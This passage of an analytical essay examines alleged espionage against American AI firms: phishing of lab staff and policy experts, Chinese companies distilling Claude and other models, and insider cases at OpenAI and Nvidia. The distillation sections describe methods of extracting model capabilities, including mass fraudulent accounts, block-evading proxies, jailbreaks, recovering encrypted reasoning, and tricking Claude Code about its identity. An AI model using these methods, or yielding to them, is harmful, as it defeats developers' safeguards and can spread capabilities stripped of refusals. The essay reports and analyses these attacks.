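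Aschenbrenner's proposal to tighten security at AI laboratories looks less innocent from Beijing. Jervis's householder could bar the windows without alarming the neighbours, but Aschenbrenner wanted to protect a lead that he expected to be decisive in war. Closed laboratories would also give Chinese analysts less information, and so more reason to spy. He could reply that an unsecured laboratory gives the lead away for nothing, which is true if the lead matters as much as he thinks. A government less sure of that should count the extra suspicion as a drawback of tighter security, though probably not as a reason to leave laboratories unsecured.

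### Phishing for AI specialists in 2024

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to give up a password or open a harmful file. *Security Brief*, by the American cybersecurity company Proofpoint, describes a May 2024 phishing campaign that used an AI-themed message to try to install software that would give the hackers remote control of a victim's computer. The message went to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with a single leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name.

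The evidence pointing to China was weak. The software was a variant of an old, widely available program that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use. Language traces in the group's earlier campaigns also suggested Chinese-speaking operators, but such traces don't show who was paying them. Proofpoint had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution, and said it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

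That October OpenAI reported that the same group, known as SweetSpecter, had tried to phish its employees by posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. (OpenAI may well have been the organisation in Proofpoint's report.) OpenAI's existing defences kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees*. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that the company banned accounts that "likely" belonged to a "suspected China-based adversary", which had also been using its models to research software weaknesses and write code. The company based this on an assessment from "a credible source", which it did not identify, as The Washington Times (2024) pointed out.

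Some of the coverage made stronger claims than OpenAI did. The PYMNTS headline changed "China-based", which describes the hackers' location, to "China-Backed", which describes who supports them. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, wrote that the attempt had revived concerns about "bad actors in Beijing". The BNN Bloomberg (2024) version of the story also mentioned the charges against the former Google engineer, Ding. Readers could easily have concluded that both cases were part of one Chinese campaign, although they had no known connection and the emails had failed to reach their targets at work.

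In the same story, China, as usual, denied that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks and complained of smear campaigns. Apart from the account bans, no public measure is known to have followed.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies and government agencies. It said the group had broken into a small number of them.

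### False invitations to policy experts

By then, some hackers were more interested in the people who advise on AI policy than in those who build AI. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) described a "China-aligned" group, which the company calls TA419, that had been impersonating well-known Americans. It was the first public report on the group, according to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026).

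In February 2026 the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military's use of Claude. From 8 July they impersonated Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House science office, and later the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. They invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate report on AI export controls. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake login page.

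Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations. According to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026), Proofpoint did not say whether the hackers had got into any accounts. At least one attempt failed. Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre, thought his message from "Parker" was slightly off and asked others in the field about it. The group had been approaching American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025, so AI policy was an addition to its earlier interests.

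Proofpoint linked the group to China by its malware, its servers, and its choice of targets, which matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Proofpoint also inferred from the targets that the hackers had "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". But if the targets help to identify the hackers as Chinese, they aren't fully independent evidence of what Chinese hackers want. Another country curious about American AI policy might have picked the same people, so the attribution depends mostly on the malware and the servers. Proofpoint published technical details that other security firms can check.

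Otto also notes that Proofpoint did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, went further and described the hackers as "believed to have been acting on behalf of China". The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Reuters, and Beijing has long denied cyberespionage while accusing the United States of hacking Chinese targets. The only response on record was Proofpoint's advice that experts check unexpected invitations through a second channel.

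### Could the spying reassure the spy?

If Proofpoint is right and the emails would have gone to Chinese intelligence, they could have helped Chinese officials judge whether US controls on AI chips are a limited military precaution or part of an effort to hold back China's whole economy. American speeches cannot settle that question, because Washington would call the controls limited in either case. Private emails from people who help shape the policy are more convincing because they are not written for Beijing. If the emails had shown modest aims, worried Chinese officials might have been reassured.

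Something like this may have happened in the Cold War. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO's headquarters, later said he had reported during a tense NATO exercise in November 1983 that the alliance was not preparing to attack. If his account is right, he gave Moscow a reason for calm that a NATO press release could not have. Historians disagree about how close the Soviet leadership came to believing an attack was coming, and so about how much his reports mattered. A German court later sentenced him to twelve years in prison for treason.

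Policy experts' emails are a less reliable source than NATO's own files, because the experts argue with one another and most of them don't decide policy. A think-tank draft calling for a total ban on chip sales could look like a government plan to someone who already expected one, and an intelligence officer who believes that Washington wants to ruin China would find emails to support that belief. The emails also have uses unrelated to reassurance, such as early warning of a new export rule, which would let Chinese companies stockpile chips before it took effect.

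This kind of spying could reassure Beijing, but Washington would have no way of knowing, because Beijing could not say that the experts' mail had reassured it without admitting to the hacking. Americans see only the false invitations. Once the operation is public, the experts become more careful about what they write, so Beijing loses its source and Americans are still alarmed.

They arguably should not be very alarmed. Of all the spying described so far, this comes closest to what a merely nervous government would do. Parker herself told Reuters that the two countries were competing over AI and that an attempt to learn about policy plans was "not surprising".

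### Why Washington said so little

Other impersonations and break-ins did bring a public response. In the summer of 2025 hackers posed as John Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee on China, in emails about trade policy. The messages went to government agencies, business groups, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government, and the committee confirmed the attempt after a newspaper revealed it, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025). Proofpoint thought this was probably intelligence gathering too, The Hacker News (2025) reported. This time it also linked the emails to a group that SecurityWeek describes as Chengdu 404, a private government contractor in Chengdu. In August 2026 the FBI publicly blamed a private Chinese company for break-ins across every branch of the federal government and said the company had sold the stolen information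 to China's intelligence services, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026).

Moolenaar was impersonated in much the same way as Parker, but he could speak for a committee of Congress and had strong reasons to do so. TA419's targets were private individuals whom Proofpoint, a security company, declined to name, and it is unclear whether they lost anything. Proofpoint made its accusation in cautious terms, against a group identified by a code name whose location is unknown.

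That left officials with little to act on. The law that the State Department used against Ding's company and its investors requires a significant theft of trade secrets and a foreign person to punish, and a failed hacking email to a think tank provides neither. In 2023, OpenAI made official action even less likely when it didn't tell the FBI about its breach.

Convenience seems to be the best explanation for officials' silence in October 2026. If Proofpoint's attribution is correct, the false invitations served Chinese intelligence more directly than anything the court found in Ding's case, but Ding's start-up had a registered name and known investors, and the State Department could put them on a sanctions list. A wish to avoid a quarrel with Beijing is a poor explanation, because the State Department announced the Ding sanctions eighteen days after Proofpoint's report. Officials may also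 have been reluctant to draw attention to spying that their own agencies do, although their public statements give no way to test this.

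## Copying models through their answers: the distillation accusations

In 2026, American officials accused Chinese companies of using disguised accounts to collect answers from American AI models, then training their own models on those answers. The companies had put millions of questions to the American models. Nobody accused them of breaking into a laboratory's network or bribing its staff. The White House sent agency heads a memo on the subject, and three security agencies published a joint advisory, whereas officials said little about the hackers who wrote to AI policy experts.

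### How distillation works

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights determine the probability of each possible next token. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and adjusts the weights of a weaker one, the student, until its answers tend to match the teacher's.

Suppose the question is when a train will arrive if it leaves at 2:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The student answers 3:35, because it has added the numbers as if they were decimals. The teacher writes that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 2:40 is 3:40, and that 35 minutes after that is 4:15. The developer adds the question and the teacher's full answer to the training data. If the student gives the successive tokens of that answer the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, training changes its weights to reduce the sum

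−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

If the student had given "4:15" a probability of 0.05, that token would add about 3.0 to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts this to about 0.2. The student learns very little from one question, but after thousands with different times and journeys, it can work out arrival times for questions it has never seen. It learns more from the written steps than from the answer alone, so distillers particularly want a teacher's reasoning.

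The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task, and the grades then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Claude this way, and of asking it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself, while distillation produces an imitation and requires the distiller to already have a model and chips. The White House accepted that such copies fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But a distiller can copy the original again whenever it improves. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during one company's distillation campaign, the company redirected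 nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Distillation is also a routine way for AI companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. Both Anthropic and the American security agencies call the technique legitimate, and it is not in itself illegal. But the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The American complaint is therefore about distillation done without permission, in disguise and on a large scale.

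One variant comes closer to taking a secret, because it recovers detailed model reasoning that some companies send to customers only in encrypted form, partly to make copying harder. In August 2026 The Stack described a paper, "Stolen Thoughts", in which eight researchers recovered such reasoning by feeding the encrypted blocks to an older, less protected model. Their findings suggested that Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, might have found a way to do the same.

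### The accusations up to April 2026

The first suspicions concerned DeepSeek. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with the company extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model, which showed that a Chinese company could come close to the best American reasoning models. OpenAI then said it had seen signs of distillation. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence", but neither he nor OpenAI published the evidence.

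In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to copy models through their answers, using new methods to hide it (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February, accusing three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after |
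|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three and the only one the US government later barred from its civilian agencies, but it accounts for less than 1% of these exchanges. MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths.

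A single request looked like one any business customer might send. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The company became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Many came through proxy services, which resell access to American models in places where their makers do not offer it. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

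Anthropic was highly confident about which companies were responsible. It said that technical data attached to the requests led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is stronger than most of what was offered in the hacking cases, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic published a summary and not the records. The company offered no evidence that anyone in the Chinese government had asked for the data.

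Anthropic also had a policy to defend, since it supports export controls on AI chips. It said that people were wrongly taking China's rapid progress as a sign that the controls had failed. In its view, the progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and distilling on such a scale required advanced chips, so the case for the controls was stronger than before. This may be true, but Anthropic was using what looked like evidence against the controls to support them, and it competes with the firms it accuses.

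The White House added its own accusation on 23 April in a memo signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. He named no company. He promised to share information with American AI developers and to "explore" ways to hold the culprits accountable.

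Some coverage treated accusations against companies in China as accusations against China itself. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the actors as "China-backed", as a headline had earlier described those behind the phishing of OpenAI. The Washington Examiner called the campaigns Chinese espionage and said the culprits were cracking into American networks, although a distiller gets a model's answers by querying it as a user would. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

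### The advisory of 8 September

The advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, was the first official document to give a detailed account of the alleged copying. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

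The agencies alleged that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The companies allegedly sent requests through proxies known as "transfer stations", switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one, and checked the quality of the answers in case the company had tampered with them. The agencies also said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

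These details fit what Anthropic had reported, and they are too specific to be mere suspicion. But the agencies did not explain how they knew them, and their dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek had released the original versions of both by January 2025, before at least eight of the twelve existed. It updated R1 and V3 later, which may account for some of these. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after the period the advisory gives. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which is an odd example of a restricted capability because OpenAI gives it away for anyone to download and adapt.

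The agencies probably merged several lists carelessly. Their errors make it easier for readers in Beijing who already doubt American accusations to dismiss the advisory. The errors do not clear DeepSeek, though, because Anthropic's evidence against it is separate.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training V3 misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure, about $5.6 million, had alarmed American investors in early 2025. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure covered only the final training run, not the research behind it.

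### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies wrote in the advisory that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not claim that the government directed it. American intelligence agencies normally use "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies followed that standard here, they saw at least a 20% chance that the government did not know. They gave no evidence for the judgement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was based on an intercepted message or on a general belief that Beijing closely monitors its AI companies.

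By September 2026 Chinese officials almost certainly had some awareness of the alleged distillation, because American companies had been making the accusation publicly for more than a year and a half. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the State Department had reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about it in April. The claim would be more interesting if it meant that officials already knew in late 2024.

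If Chinese officials knew about the distillation and let it continue, that would be little evidence of hostility, because almost any government would do the same. Beijing has little reason to enforce American companies' terms of service against domestic companies it hopes will succeed, especially when those American companies refuse to sell to its citizens. The six rival firms could also have done the same thing without a common order, since each stood to save money and time and could see what the others were releasing.

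The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* has better evidence of state interest. Jamestown, an American research organisation, found published Chinese papers on distilling leading models, some of them about avoiding detection. It reports that researchers linked to the Chinese army, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences did much of this work, and that Chinese institutions already use distilled models, or propose to use them, for surveillance, cyber and military purposes. Washington therefore has reason to worry about where copied abilities end up. But the evidence does not show that anyone in the army told MiniMax to copy Claude, and military researchers in any country would study a cheap way to get better models.

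As with the White House memo, the press dropped some of the caution. The agencies had called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but CyberScoop wrote that they considered it a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy". It also called the distillation illegal, while the agencies had described it as a violation of terms of use. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) attributed the attempted theft to the country in its headline. Someone who read only these accounts would have thought the Chinese state was stealing American AI, which the agencies had not alleged.

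### Theft or a standard technique

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, answered the day after the advisory appeared. She asked the United States not to make unfounded accusations or smear China, and credited China's AI progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). AFP's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026) adds that China accused the United States of double standards. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

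Chinese officials seem to have taken a different line in private. Reuters reported in November that at talks in July they had defended distillation as a standard technique. Defending the practice is hard to reconcile with denying that it happened, but the two positions are consistent if Beijing is objecting to the word "theft".

The word does need defending, because a trade secret has to be secret and American companies sell the answers at issue to the public. The State Department used a law against trade-secret theft to sanction Ding's backers in October, but Ding had taken internal design documents. To use the same law against MiniMax, the department would have to argue that something in the answers was secret. It could probably make a better case about hidden reasoning than about ordinary replies.

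The accusation of double standards also has some merit. American companies trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. When Anthropic made its accusations, Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, found that American technology companies disagreed about distillation. Still, the writers could sue Anthropic in California, while Anthropic would have a much harder time enforcing its terms against a company in Shanghai that had signed up under thousands of false names.

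The strongest American arguments concern the commercial and safety harms of distillation, whatever the practice is called. The policy analyst Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing power for research since 2024. They have to earn that money back from customers, while a competitor that has distilled their models can charge far less or give its own away. Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety risk, because a student model learns whatever its developer chooses to train it on and so can acquire the teacher's skill in biology or hacking without learning to refuse dangerous requests. Both harms would be real even if every Chinese company involved cared only about profit.

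### How much of China's progress it explains

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale alone does not show how much distillation mattered, because the same number of tokens could be trivial or decisive depending on how a company used them. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly text from the web, and even ten billion tokens of Claude's answers would be less than 0.1% of that. However, companies teach a model to reason and follow instructions in a later stage that needs far less data, where a few hundred thousand good examples can make a large difference.

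DeepSeek has denied the central charge. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used in its early training contained some AI-written text. They said R1 had learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. Other laboratories have since obtained good results with similar methods, which makes the researchers' account plausible for R1 but is not evidence about what DeepSeek did with Claude afterwards.

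People with inside knowledge also disagree. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. On the day of the advisory, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", even as the agencies warned that distillation threatened American leadership. Bessent has a point about pure imitation, but a company can distil a model and then improve the result by its own methods.

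The Just Security article is probably the fairest on this question. It calls for sanctions on the Chinese laboratories and argues that the scale of the campaigns proves distillation is valuable to them, but it concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any one laboratory.

American officials can go on believing that their chip controls work and that China advances by cheating if distillation explains most of China's progress, but if it explains only a little, they have to accept that China is a capable competitor. Chinese officials have an incentive to say it explains little, since they present the country's AI as proof of self-reliance. An American claim that this AI is mostly copied sounds to them like a refusal to accept that China could succeed on its own.

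### Which measures rest on distillation

The US government published its ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies on 20 October, six weeks after the advisory and a day after it sanctioned Ding's backers. The timing alone does not establish that the accusations led to the ban. Xinhua reported that the Chinese commerce ministry protested against an order to stop using AI from "Chinese companies".

The order covers only one developer, DeepSeek, along with its affiliates and other firms' products built on its models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) shows that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued it on 24 July, more than six weeks before the distillation advisory. The department was concerned about American data because DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the law gives the security services wide access to private companies' systems. Questions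 typed by a federal employee could therefore end up with Chinese intelligence. The department also warned that the models might contain malware and pointed to serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

These reasons would apply equally to a DeepSeek model built without any answers from Claude. DHS may still have had the earlier accusations in mind, since the White House memo had come out three months before. A law passed in December 2025 had already targeted the use of DeepSeek in national security systems.

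The two November measures rely even less on the distillation accusations. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report criticising American companies for adopting Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that they called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and wanted to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their reported worry was that American companies would come to depend on the models. Distillation may partly explain why the models are so cheap, but companies would depend on them just as much if it did not.

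A new chip rule had taken effect the day before. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to run Nvidia chips they could not import. The rule may make distillation harder because training a student model requires chips, an argument Anthropic had made in February. But the rule limits every kind of training, and it extends controls that the United States began in 2022, before the accusations against DeepSeek.

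The measures that do rest on distillation have hurt Chinese companies much less. In its memo, the White House promised to share information and consider penalties. The State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments. The advisory recommended that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, exchange intelligence with one another and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to spoil the training data. Anthropic had already tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups. Companies that follow this advice will become more closed and more suspicious of their customers, and honest users they mistake for distillers may get worse answers without knowing it.

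Penalties would come from a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April, the day before the memo. It would create a public list of companies that extract American models' capabilities and allow the president to freeze their assets. The Commerce Department would also decide whether to restrict exports to them. The committee also asked for evidence that the public accusations lacked. Before any penalties, the government would have 180 days to report who did what, including any material help from a foreign government. A second report would cover the role of distillation in each laboratory's work.

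### Talking while accusing

The two governments have kept talking about AI despite the accusations, which have twice come close to planned meetings. Kratsios sent his memo three weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet on 14 May, according to The Next Web. The agencies released their advisory in the same month as another planned meeting, at which the Associated Press expected AI governance to come up. Officials could have waited a few weeks in each case to protect the diplomacy. They may have wanted to raise the subject from a stronger position, or the agencies may have worked to their own timetable.

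In its October protest, the Chinese commerce ministry urged Washington to carry out the "important consensus" between the two leaders. Mao Ning had already appealed to the leaders' consensus on the 9th, when the September meeting was still only planned, so the ministry's wording is not evidence that the meeting took place or produced a new agreement.

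## Two unproved insider cases in autumn 2026: OpenAI and Nvidia

The distillation accusations concerned outsiders querying American models, but in October and November 2026 American attention turned to people with personal access to the companies. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with secretly recording conversations in its offices. Unnamed officials then told the New York Times that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman close to the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was working for the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. By early December no court had found either of them to be a spy, and neither was publicly known to face an espionage charge.

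### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, 35, joined OpenAI in July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that on 30 September OpenAI staff found a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments in that room. The company concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and the complaint became public four days later.

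The complaint accuses him of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) reports that the offence carries up to five years in prison. Because the charge is eavesdropping, prosecutors do not have to prove that he took a trade secret or meant to help anyone. They did not charge him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent when he was arrested, and reports from late November still mention only the eavesdropping charge.

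Prosecutors have since said that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens recorded at OpenAI during September, many containing discussions of "what may be trade secrets". Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that he allegedly had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content, and that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government. Investigators also say he used his wife's chatbot account to learn how to build a recorder and encrypt its memory card.

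If these descriptions are accurate, the eavesdropping case looks strong. But Focal News's report that cameras filmed Alfozan planting "the device" on 5 October cannot be right as it stands, because OpenAI had found the first recorder five days earlier. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* prints a still from 5 October, captioned only as showing him looking behind a television.

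Evidence of a tie to the Saudi state emerged in the argument over bail. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that a member of the royal family exchanged WhatsApp messages with Alfozan throughout 2025 and 2026 and was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. In May the royal wrote that the kingdom needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He allegedly planned to fly one-way to Riyadh with his family on 12 October. His wife and infant son left without him. Prosecutors quoted in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* say a Saudi military official bought their tickets. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay Alfozan's entire bail. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would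 stand at $10 million, called it something like "a blank check", and on 19 October ordered Alfozan held until trial.

All this is good evidence that Alfozan might flee, but much weaker evidence that Saudi Arabia sent him to spy. A government building an AI industry would naturally try to hire back a citizen who worked at OpenAI. The bail offer looks more suspicious, but the consulate might well have made it even if he wasn't spying for anyone. Saudi officials have paid bail for citizens accused of ordinary crimes, including a student in Oregon who was charged over a fatal hit-and-run and disappeared in 2017 before his trial.

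By 24 November Tse had changed his mind about bail. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) describes a defence motion saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. "The government doesn't have that." He released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and orders to stay in Northern California. Alfozan was to put up half the money, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

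Tse was deciding whether Alfozan would come back for his trial, not whether he was guilty, and "right now" left room for more evidence. Prosecutors said the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was over. The day after the ruling, they asked for Alfozan to be returned to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. His lawyer says he has kept to the conditions of his release. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, and he is presumed innocent, even of the eavesdropping, unless a jury convicts him.

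### From one Saudi engineer to Chinese staff

The officials who announced the arrest did not accuse Saudi Arabia of anything, but they talked about much more than eavesdropping. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the case showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" mattered to national security. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, spoke of people who "seek to steal our technology", though he had not charged Alfozan with theft. The Justice Department's counterintelligence section was helping with the case, which suggests prosecutors were looking for a foreign connection but not that they had found one.

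Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report in which an unnamed Middle East expert said the Saudi government was almost certainly involved, because nobody does such a thing without being paid. The expert was guessing at Alfozan's motive, which could also have been commercial, since he was a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm and had a prospective job offer. Prosecutors have not said what he meant to do with the recordings.

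Public debate then widened from one Saudi to foreigners in general. The day after the complaint became public, Palmer Luckey, head of the weapons maker Anduril, and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire repeated their argument that the industry should concentrate on hiring American citizens. Maguire wrote that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". A day later, Sexton (2026) published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* Two OpenAI employees told the Post that staff were having tense conversations about what the arrest meant for immigrant workers. One said colleagues had discussed whether it might lead the Trump administration to press the company harder not to hire foreigners.

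The Post connected the arrest to long-standing complaints that technology companies with many foreign workers were breeding grounds for Chinese espionage. It also recalled that in March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had cited Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China as one reason for the department's dispute with the company. Michael wrote that seven months before Alfozan became publicly known, so the arrest cannot have caused his suspicion, but it gave people who already worried about Chinese employees an occasion to repeat their concerns.

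The case provides almost no evidence about Chinese employees. Leavy reports that Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee. If he was guilty and working for Riyadh, a friendly government was willing to spy on an AI company, which if anything makes such spying a weaker sign of hostility. No American measure against Saudi Arabia is known to have followed. Buchanan expected governments to judge an intrusion partly by how much they already trusted the intruder. The American reaction to Alfozan fits that well, since Washington trusts Riyadh more than Beijing and the case left many Americans more worried about China even though the suspect was Saudi.

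OpenAI itself had made the case for foreign staff. In April Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of its national security team, called them a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship. She said only half of the world's 300 leading AI researchers were American, and that OpenAI's own foreign staff included Chinese nationals. OpenAI has an obvious interest in hiring whom it likes, but by her figures a citizens-only rule would exclude half of those leading researchers, and some of the people it shut out would go to work for the rivals it was meant to guard against.

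### What the companies did

The companies did not publicly adopt such a rule. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on what they were doing instead. OpenAI had hired from the CIA and put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, with different access rules for public and private meeting rooms. Anthropic had recruited people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs watching its own staff, and said that it vets personnel strictly and controls their access. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

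Much of this started before the arrest. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. The same year, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The Financial Times did not date every measure, so the bugging case may have sped some of them up. But the companies were already moving towards the kind of security Aschenbrenner had asked for in 2024.

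The measures address different dangers. In the filing for its November stock market listing, Anthropic warned that people using false identities had applied for jobs, and that hostile states might put pressure on employees after they joined. Identity checks address the first danger, but they would not have stopped Alfozan, who worked under his own name. Better control of who could enter the conference room might have stopped him, and it would work equally well against a Saudi, Chinese or American eavesdropper. Watching employees for signs of pressure is harder to do evenly. Beijing can more easily threaten an employee who has relatives in China, and a security team that acts on this will watch Chinese staff more closely, even if it suspects none of them.

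### The allegation concerning Nvidia

The second case became public through leaks. Steele (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals*, traces it to a New York Times story of 29 October, which reported that the US government had identified Alice Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset. The story also said that surveillance aimed at her had picked up Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes the newspaper's 6 November report, which named the agency as the MSS.

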